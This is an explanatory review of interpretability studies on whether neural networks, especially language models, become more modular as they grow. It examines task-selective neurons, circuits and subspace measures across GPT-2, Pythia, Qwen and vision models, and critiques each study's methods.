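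GPT-2's overlap ratio was 2.67, not far below the 3.5 of the two large models with the lowest ratios. Han and colleagues also calculated Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the values. It was 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for every large model. By this measure, GPT-2's effect is a little over half as strong as the weakest effect among the large models, though Han and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude weaker.

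Most of the effect came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and Cohen's d to 0.17, so there was little sign of separate neurons for the three kinds of reasoning. Leaving out formal or social reasoning instead raised the ratio above 4, within the range of the large models, but Cohen's d stayed below 0.5. The ratio alone is therefore a poor way to compare GPT-2 with larger models.

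Although GPT-2 is small, it has distinct neurons for language, the only domain it handles well. This supports a link between separation and ability.

The comparison doesn't isolate size, because GPT-2 differs from the large models in several other ways. Its developers trained it on far less text, including little code, and did not tune it to follow instructions, although many of the prompts contain instructions. Han and colleagues analyzed only problems the large models answered correctly, but they had to drop this rule for GPT-2.

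Another problem is that the lists differ in length. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons per task, compared with 1,311 to 2,523 in the large models. Two lists of 37 that share a single neuron have a Jaccard overlap of 1.4%, so GPT-2's scores are much coarser. The large models' results also depend on the 0.1% cutoff. Their average overlap ratio was 5.4 with the top 0.05% of neurons, 2.1 with the top 1% and 1.4 with the top 5%.

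### Circuits in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters

Models between GPT-2 and the six large ones could show at what size the divisions appear, but the closest study measured something else. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks test the form of language, such as grammar. The other five, labelled "functional" in the paper, use language for other purposes, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple.

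For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance:

preserved share = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score is the model's score when all its activations come from an altered version of the problem. If the full model scores 0.9 and the corrupted score is 0.1, a circuit must score at least 0.78.

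Hanna and colleagues found a median Jaccard overlap of 0.15 between circuits for two formal tasks, and 0.11 between circuits for two functional tasks or for one of each. By this measure, the formal tasks barely form a group. But when they used one task's circuit to perform another task, it did better on tasks from its own group than on those from the other. Two circuits can therefore share few connections and still do similar work.

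These results don't show that abilities become separate somewhere between 8 and 24 billion parameters. In Hanna and colleagues' graphs, a whole MLP layer is a single node, so two tasks that rely on different neurons in the same layer can have identical connections. Han and colleagues found most of their separation inside shared layers, where this method can't detect it. Hanna and colleagues' functional group also mixes abilities that Han and colleagues assign to different domains.

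### Language-selective neurons in three sizes

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) report a measure that does rise with model size. They studied how three models process English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each MLP neuron, they calculated each kind of text's share of the activation by dividing the neuron's average activation on that kind by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron that responds equally to all four has a share of 25% for each. They called a neuron selective if one share exceeded 60%.

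To measure damage, they zeroed the activations of the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one kind of text and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting that text. They subtracted the damage caused by disabling the same number of random neurons.

The damage is measured in nats. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the token's surprisal is −ln p nats, so a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00. Each additional nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The last column of the table shows the average damage as a factor of this kind.

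| Model | MLP neurons | Selective neurons | Average damage (nats) | Fall in a typical token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250,880 | 1.14% | 1.82 | 6-fold |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 229,376 | 0.65% | 2.19 | 9-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 0.84% | 3.37 | 29-fold |

Disabling selective neurons does steadily more damage as models get larger, although the share of neurons that are selective does not rise steadily. Disabling the neurons for one kind of text had almost no effect on the other kinds, with average changes between −0.06 and 0.01 nats. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more heavily on their selective neurons, even though they don't have proportionally more of them.

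Three models from three families are weak evidence for a trend, and most of the rise may come from one language. Disabling the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B caused 8.58 nats of damage, so the other three kinds of text must average only about 1.6 nats in that model, less than the overall average for either smaller model. When Armstrong and colleagues disabled 0.5% of the neurons, the damage to Chinese was 6.09 nats in Mistral-7B and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

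Training data could explain this difference. A model trained on a lot of Chinese may process it with many neurons, including some it uses for other languages, while a model trained on little Chinese may rely on a small specialized set. In all three models, damage to English built up most slowly as more neurons were disabled, which fits this explanation. The models also split text into tokens differently, so damage per token is not fully comparable between them.

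The lists for different languages had a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.3%, but this is weak evidence of separation because a neuron's four shares add up to 100%, so a high share for Chinese leaves little room for a high share for Spanish. Lists for academic subjects, such as biomedicine and history, barely overlapped either, yet disabling the neurons on them caused no clearly selective damage. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any subject.

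Armstrong and colleagues attribute this contrast to training data rather than model size. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on each changes different weights. Biology and physics texts share much of their vocabulary. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time, so subjects may be separate in a way that is not visible in individual neurons.

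The code neurons do not follow the upward trend. Compared with disabling random neurons, disabling them lowered accuracy on math word problems by 17.3 points in the smallest model, 24.0 in the middle one and 16.0 in the largest. These figures come from only 150 problems, but they are consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code use many of the same neurons.

### Better multilingual models share more neurons

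More capable models can also keep their abilities less separate. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares shared neurons, which matter for several languages, with those that matter for only one. Each group makes up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. The proportion of shared neurons is larger in later generations of a model series and in models that perform better across languages.

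*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes a similar shift within single training runs of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. It reports that the 500 neurons most closely tied to a concept in each language change from language-specific to shared.

These results are compatible with some neurons being selective for one language. A model may need separate neurons to produce Spanish and Chinese words while using the same ones for the meaning of "earthquake" in both. Armstrong and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they favor one language, so a growing group of shared neurons would not show up in their lists. Whether separation rises or falls with ability may depend, then, on whether two tasks can use the same computation.

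### One family at three sizes

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare three sizes of Qwen2.5, which avoids the problem of comparing different model families. Their algorithm sorts neurons and text samples into matching groups without needing a list of abilities in advance. A programming group, for example, contains programming questions and the neurons that respond most strongly to them.

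The algorithm maximizes the product of two scores. Activation modularity is the average normalized activation of neurons on the samples in their own group. The balance score rewards groups of similar size:

balance = K / Σ [1 / (neurons in group k × samples in group k)]

where K is the number of groups. With ten groups, the results were:

| Model | Activation modularity | Balance score (millions) | Product (millions) |
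|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.711 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.784 | 26.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 |

The product more than doubles, but essentially all of the increase comes from the larger models having more neurons. The balance score grows with the number of neurons. If all groups are the same size, doubling the number of neurons doubles the score without making the groups any more distinct. From the smallest to the largest model, the balance score and the number of MLP neurons both rose by a factor of 2.1.

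Activation modularity, which does not have this problem, does not rise steadily with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model had the highest value and the 7-billion-parameter model the lowest, including with 5, 15 and 20 groups. Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with other clustering methods rather than with randomized activations, so we can't tell how much of each score would arise by chance. They also did not disable the groups to see which abilities declined.

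Even if average separation stays the same, the abilities that share neurons may change. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons involved in recalling 12 types of fact. The pattern of overlap between these types differed greatly between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one. But Han and colleagues found similar patterns in all six of their models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, perhaps because their domains are much broader.

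### A small group of neurons becomes more specialized

The strongest evidence for an effect of size comes from the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of the same text. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through a Pythia model and a similarly sized model from the OPT family. They matched two neurons if each was the one in its model whose activations correlated most strongly with the other's.

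Larger models had more of these recurring neurons, but their number grew more slowly than the total number of neurons. For most pairs of model families, the number of recurring neurons was proportional to the total raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many recurring ones, and their share would fall by at least half. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

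The recurring neurons also became more specialized as models grew. For each one, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages were code or mathematics and fewer were general prose or conversation. The other neurons showed no such shift.

One recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to the programming language JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A score of 1 would mean finding every JavaScript function and nothing else. A nonrecurring neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09.

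They explain the trend with a model of superposition in which features compete for a limited amount of space. Feature r, counting from the most important, has importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. Its isolation sᵣ measures how far a single neuron is devoted to it. A network with N neurons chooses the isolations that maximize

Σ r^−β × log(1 + sᵣ), with Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that further isolation brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, an extra unit of isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

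sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and sᵣ = 0 for all other features

The cutoff r₀, the rank beyond which features have no isolation, grows roughly in proportion to N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. If β is 2 and r₀ is 100, the 50th feature has an isolation of 3 and the 150th has none. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff rises to about 200, the 50th feature's isolation rises to 15, and the 150th gains some isolation. A larger network could therefore give rarer features, such as those for a particular programming language, neurons of their own. The theory also predicts that the remaining neurons stay mixed and make up a growing share of the network.

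The Pythia models were trained on the same text, so greater exposure to code can't explain the specialization. The larger models' greater ability might still explain it, since they generally perform better after the same training. Dravid and colleagues did not disable the recurring neurons, so their results show which texts these neurons respond to, but not whether damaging one ability would leave another intact.

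### A proposed threshold for physical reasoning

Li and Li report that a separate module for physical reasoning is absent from the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models but present in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They measured only the 410-million-parameter model themselves. Their evidence for the other two is secondhand, from analyses of the official checkpoints, and they describe the threshold between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters as a prediction.

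They have preregistered a test, meaning that they fixed the criteria in advance, but have not run it. It would train a 2.8-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and check three conditions:

- The loss on physical reasoning falls steadily to below 90% of its starting value.
- The overlap between physical reasoning tasks rises above 1.5 times its baseline and stays high for at least five steps.
- The overlap rises only after the learning begins.

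The 410-million-parameter model does not meet the first condition, because its loss fell by only 7% in 85 steps. If the larger model learned physical reasoning without the rise in overlap, ability alone would not be enough to produce a module.

The planned 50-step run may be too short to settle the question. It covers about 105 million tokens, or 0.035% of a normal Pythia run. In the smaller model, the largest jump in overlap between grammar tasks came around step 80, so a negative result at step 50 could mean only that the module had not formed yet.

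A size threshold might also reflect the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which has little to do with physics. Each question in the physical reasoning tasks follows two solved examples, because Han and colleagues found that accuracy was too low without them. A model that cannot learn from these examples may fail the tasks regardless of what it has learned about floating or melting. Li and Li list this as one of three possible explanations.

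### Size, training or ability?

If larger models keep their abilities more separate, three things could explain it. Extra neurons might allow more specialization, longer training might sort abilities into different neurons, or separation might appear whenever a model learns to do a task. The table shows how experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

| Experiment | If size matters | If training matters | If ability matters |
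|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two sizes after equal training, on tasks both do equally well | The larger model is more separate | No difference | No difference |
| Keep training one model after its accuracy levels off | No change | Separation changes | No change |
| Teach a small model a task it could not do | Little change | Little change if the extra training is short | Separation appears |

The Pythia models and simple grammar tasks would suit the first experiment, since even GPT-2 does well on grammar. The last experiment needs a control model that receives the same amount of extra training on unrelated text.

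For broad domains, existing results best fit the explanation that separation depends on ability. The six large models perform about equally well, and their separation shows no trend with size, while GPT-2 has distinct neurons only for the domain it handles well. Training is harder to rule out, because GPT-2 was trained on far less text than any of the six. Zhang and colleagues' T5 became more modular early in training without changing size, but its abilities were improving at the same time.

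These explanations could both be true. A larger model may learn physical reasoning because of its size, and then develop separate neurons for it because it has learned it. In that case, separation would rise with size until the model could do the task, then level off. If extra neurons increase separation directly, it should keep rising. Comparing models with 1 to 24 billion parameters from one family on Han and colleagues' tasks would cover the range where the two predictions are most likely to differ.

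## Does the trend depend on looking at neurons or at subspaces?

The trend can depend on whether modularity is measured in neurons or in subspaces, because two abilities may use the same neurons but depend on separate directions in activation space. A score for neurons can therefore change with model size while a score for subspaces stays the same. In the Pythia models, small sets of neurons match individual features somewhat better on average as the models grow. For subspaces, the best evidence comes from image networks, where the trend differs between model families.

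### Three nested tests

Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and split the result into three blocks, one for ability A, one for ability B and one for everything else. Their three tests differ in which matrices they allow. The neuron-level modularity test only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs entirely to one block. The orthogonal modularity test allows rotations, which mix neurons but keep the new axes at right angles. The linear modularity test also allows axes that are not at right angles, but it limits the matrix's condition number, which is the most the matrix stretches any direction divided by the least.

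Suppose two neurons carry a quantity a, which ability A depends on, and a quantity b, which ability B depends on. If their activations are a and b, reordering the neurons is enough to group them by ability. If the activations are (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, both neurons carry both quantities, but a 45° rotation recovers a and b. If they are a + 0.6b and 0.8b, no rotation can separate the quantities, because the directions for a and b are only 53° apart. A linear map still can, since subtracting 0.75 times the second activation from the first gives a. The map's condition number is 2, and it would have to be higher if the directions were closer together.

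### Recurrent networks with the same size and different answers

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 simple tasks. They then compared two tasks with no obvious computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They searched for a matrix that let a simple readout perform each task from its own block. To test the result, they set one block to zero at every time step and ran the network on 500 new trials per task.

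They scored the damage with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended loss of accuracy − larger unintended loss

with negative values counted as zero. Another set of networks, which judged either the motion or the color of a noisy stimulus, provides an example. Their accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered it to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for color. Removing the color block lowered it to 55.8% for color and 84.6% for motion. The smaller intended loss is 0.314 and the larger unintended loss is 0.036, so the index is 0.278. Guessing would give 50%, so the index could not be much above 0.37 for these networks.

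| Networks | Neurons | Rotations | Linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus units | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh units | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion or color, tanh units | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Softplus units have only positive activations, while tanh units range from −1 to 1. With softplus, 74% of units varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% with tanh. Someone studying single neurons would therefore call the softplus network modular but not the tanh network, although both have the same size and learned the same tasks. A more thorough search for the best assignment of tanh units to blocks raised the index only to 0.08.

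The separation is incomplete even with linear maps. In the motion and color networks, removing the third block lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two tasks also rely on a shared block.

### A more flexible search finds more

Every reordering of neurons is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is linear, so the best possible separation cannot get worse as the test moves from reorderings to orthogonal maps to linear maps. For 256 units, a rotation has 32,640 adjustable numbers and a general linear map has 65,536. For the 11-task networks, Saha and colleagues also started the linear search from the best rotation and kept the best version found during the search. Some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is therefore built into the method. The index could still fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network because they chose the best version using a substitute measure,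 not the index itself.

Testing on new trials rules out a map that only fits noise in the training trials. But a map this flexible might still separate any two tasks, so Saha and colleagues added other controls. In the motion and color networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Among the 11 tasks, pairs that share a computation never scored above 0.052, even with the best settings. These results are good evidence that the separation reflects how the networks work.

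The limit on the condition number constrains the maps less in the image experiments, where some had condition numbers of about 10,000. In two dimensions, such a map could widely separate directions that were only 0.01° apart. Saha and colleagues found separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so these extreme maps can't explain all of the separation.

The flexibility of linear maps is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes. A map has 590,000 parameters for Pythia-160M, whose layers have 768 dimensions, and 2.56 million for GPT-2 XL, whose layers have 1,600. Saha and colleagues fitted the maps for both models to the same 3,900 groups of sentences, so GPT-2 XL could score higher simply because its map is more flexible. A control with shuffled labels at each size would show how much this matters.

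### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues tested whether each block places the right examples close together, rather than removing the blocks and measuring the damage. A good content block should put different paintings of the same scene near each other, and a good style block should do the same for different scenes in the same style.

A researcher can read information from a direction that the network hardly depends on. In the motion and color networks, for example, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, with an R² of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

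The image results do allow comparisons within families. Every test image shared its style with 99 others. The style ratio in the table is based on the share of an image's 99 nearest neighbors that have the same style. It is that share in the style block divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio does the same for content, with the blocks reversed. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

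| Family, from smallest to largest | Style ratio, neurons | Style ratio, linear maps | Content ratio, linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny, Small, Base, Large | 0.99, 0.92, 0.98, 0.88 | 4.0, 10.0, 11.8, 17.0 | 3.1, 5.0, 2.8, 5.4 |
| Swin Tiny, Small, Base, Large | 1.19, 1.10, 1.10, 1.12 | 14.2, 9.2, 16.1, 14.9 | 6.2, 4.9, 5.3, 6.2 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, Base, Large | 1.11, 0.95, 0.97 | 13.7, 15.3, 12.9 | 6.3, 10.1, 8.4 |
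| VGG-11, 13, 16, 19 | 1.73, 1.85, 2.11, 1.36 | 14.0, 13.7, 11.1, 9.9 | 2.9, 3.1, 3.8, 3.7 |

In the ViT family of vision transformers, the style ratio for linear maps more than quadruples as the models get larger, while the ratio for neurons stays close to 1, so looking only at neurons would miss the trend. The result isn't general, since the style ratio falls with size in VGG and has no steady direction in Swin or ConvNeXt. ViT layers also widen with size, from 192 to 1,024 dimensions, which gives the maps more freedom. But Swin Large is twice as wide as Swin Tiny and has about the same ratio, so width alone isn't enough to raise it.

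Differences between model families can be larger than differences between sizes. In the ResNets, the style ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3, even with linear maps. All these results come from a single split of the data, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences would recur with a different split.

Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in three language models. Their score is the right block's retrieval accuracy minus the wrong block's, divided by the right block's. With linear maps, the scores for grammar were 0.98 in Pythia-160M, 0.94 in Pythia-410M and 0.95 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The scores for meaning were 0.80, 0.66 and 0.79. Neither set shows a trend with size. With neurons, the grammar scores were 0.17, 0.33 and 0, but GPT-2 XL belongs to a different model family, so its zero is not evidence that separation between neurons disappears with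 size.

"Neuron" also seems to mean something different in these language results. Saha and colleagues used a whole layer's output, averaged over the sentence. In a transformer, that output is normally the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special role, so there is little reason to expect them to match grammar or meaning. The neurons inside MLP layers are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The neuron test can therefore fail on the residual stream without contradicting studies that find specialized MLP neurons.

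### Single neurons across the Pythia models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature of the text from at most k neurons. If a classifier with k = 1 can detect French, the layer has a neuron that closely tracks French. They tested more than 100 features, reduced k from 256 to 1, and measured performance on text not used to train the classifiers.

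On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. The change was clearest for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. Parts of speech and compound words showed little change. But the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties, such as capitalization.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two reasons for the mixed results. Larger models may learn rarer features and give some of them dedicated neurons, and they may also split a broad feature across several narrower neurons. For example, a small model could have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet.

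Splitting a feature among several neurons can lower the score even as the neurons become more specialized. Suppose one neuron in a small model detects every word in capitals and nothing else. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 1. Suppose a larger model has three neurons that each detect a different third of these words and nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so the best F1 score with one neuron falls to 0.5. With all three neurons (k = 3), it returns to 1. The lower score at k = 1 would look like a loss of modularity, although the larger model has only divided the feature more finely.

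How a feature is represented also varies by layer. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found compound words such as "social security" represented by combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Neurons that track a whole context, such as French text or Python code, were mostly in the middle layers. An average over features can therefore change with the choice of features, even when the models are the same.

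Larger models also have more neurons to choose from, which makes a good match easier to find. Testing on new text reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because a wider layer is more likely to contain a neuron that happens to track the feature.

The trend with model size can reverse depending on whether researchers remove one neuron or a fixed percentage of neurons. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the error on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so one neuron is a much smaller part of it. When Armstrong and colleagues instead disabled a fixed 2% of neurons, the average damage rose with size across their three models.

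### Larger models still share dimensions

Adding dimensions does not necessarily end superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a simple network that compresses many features into m dimensions and then reconstructs them. When the network represented nearly all the features with some overlap, its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

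The explanation is geometric. If v vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, with v greater than m, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of

(v − m) / [m(v − 1)]

or more. For 50,000 vectors, this minimum is about 0.0013 in 768 dimensions and 0.0002 in 4,096. The vectors still outnumber the dimensions in the larger space, but they can interfere with each other less.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the matrix that turns a model's final activations into predictions, which has one vector for each token. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. Abilities could therefore plausibly interfere less in larger models without moving to separate neurons.

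The overlap trend is only indirect evidence, because the vectors represent tokens rather than abilities. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the trend alone doesn't show that training arranges the vectors better in larger models. A subspace score would have the same problem if it improved at the same rate for random directions.

### Are neurons in larger models easier to interpret?

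In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that activated a unit in an image network strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine networks, neither larger models nor larger training sets seemed to make the units easier to interpret. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

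Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about language models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and writes that "bigger models learn narrower neurons".

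The published figures don't establish that trend. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. The rise from 70% to 90% may not be an effect of size, because the 70% figure counts neurons and the 90% figure counts poles. If 10% of poles are unclear, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one unclear pole. Some of the remaining neurons may have a different clear meaning at each pole, and a count of neurons with one meaning would exclude them. The two models also differ in age, design and training data.

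Better tools and a different standard can have a much larger effect than anything in this comparison. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the network has not changed since. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the new definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and thinks several of the examples still combine unrelated meanings.

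Other recent work also favors studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Both results concern how useful neurons are as a unit of analysis, so neither establishes a trend with model size.

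A neuron with a single clear meaning may still not belong to a single module. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an older image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a V-shaped outline, rather than a mixture of unrelated concepts as researchers had thought. If so, the neuron detects one feature that matters for recognizing both cats and cars. Neurons could therefore become easier to interpret as networks grow, while task-neuron overlap stays the same or rises.

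### A case where the two levels disagree

Three hypothetical networks have 4, 8 and 16 neurons. Each has two abilities, A and B, and each ability depends on one signal. The smallest network uses neurons 1 and 2 for A and neurons 3 and 4 for B. The middle network uses neurons 1 to 6 for A and 3 to 8 for B. The largest uses all 16 neurons for both.

Each signal is spread equally across the neurons that carry it. Where abilities A and B share neurons, their signals have the same sign in half of those neurons and opposite signs in the other half. These effects cancel, so the directions for A and B are at right angles in all three networks.

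We can score the neurons by removing the best available set for each ability and measuring the share of the signal lost instead of the loss of accuracy. In the middle network, neurons 1 and 2 carry a third of A's signal and none of B's, while neurons 7 and 8 do the reverse. Removing these pairs gives an index of 1/3 − 0 = 0.33. Adding a shared neuron to either pair doesn't raise the index, because it damages both signals equally. In the largest network, every neuron carries 1/16 of each signal, so no choice of neurons harms one ability more than the other.

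| | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons used by each ability | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Task-neuron overlap | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Index for neurons | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Index after rotation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After a rotation, one axis carries all of A's signal and another carries all of B's, so removing either axis destroys one ability and leaves the other intact. A study of neurons would find that modularity disappears as the networks grow, while a study of subspaces would find no change, and both would be correct about what they measured. In the largest network, deleting neurons could not remove A without damaging B, but someone who knew A's direction could remove A alone by deleting that direction from the activations.
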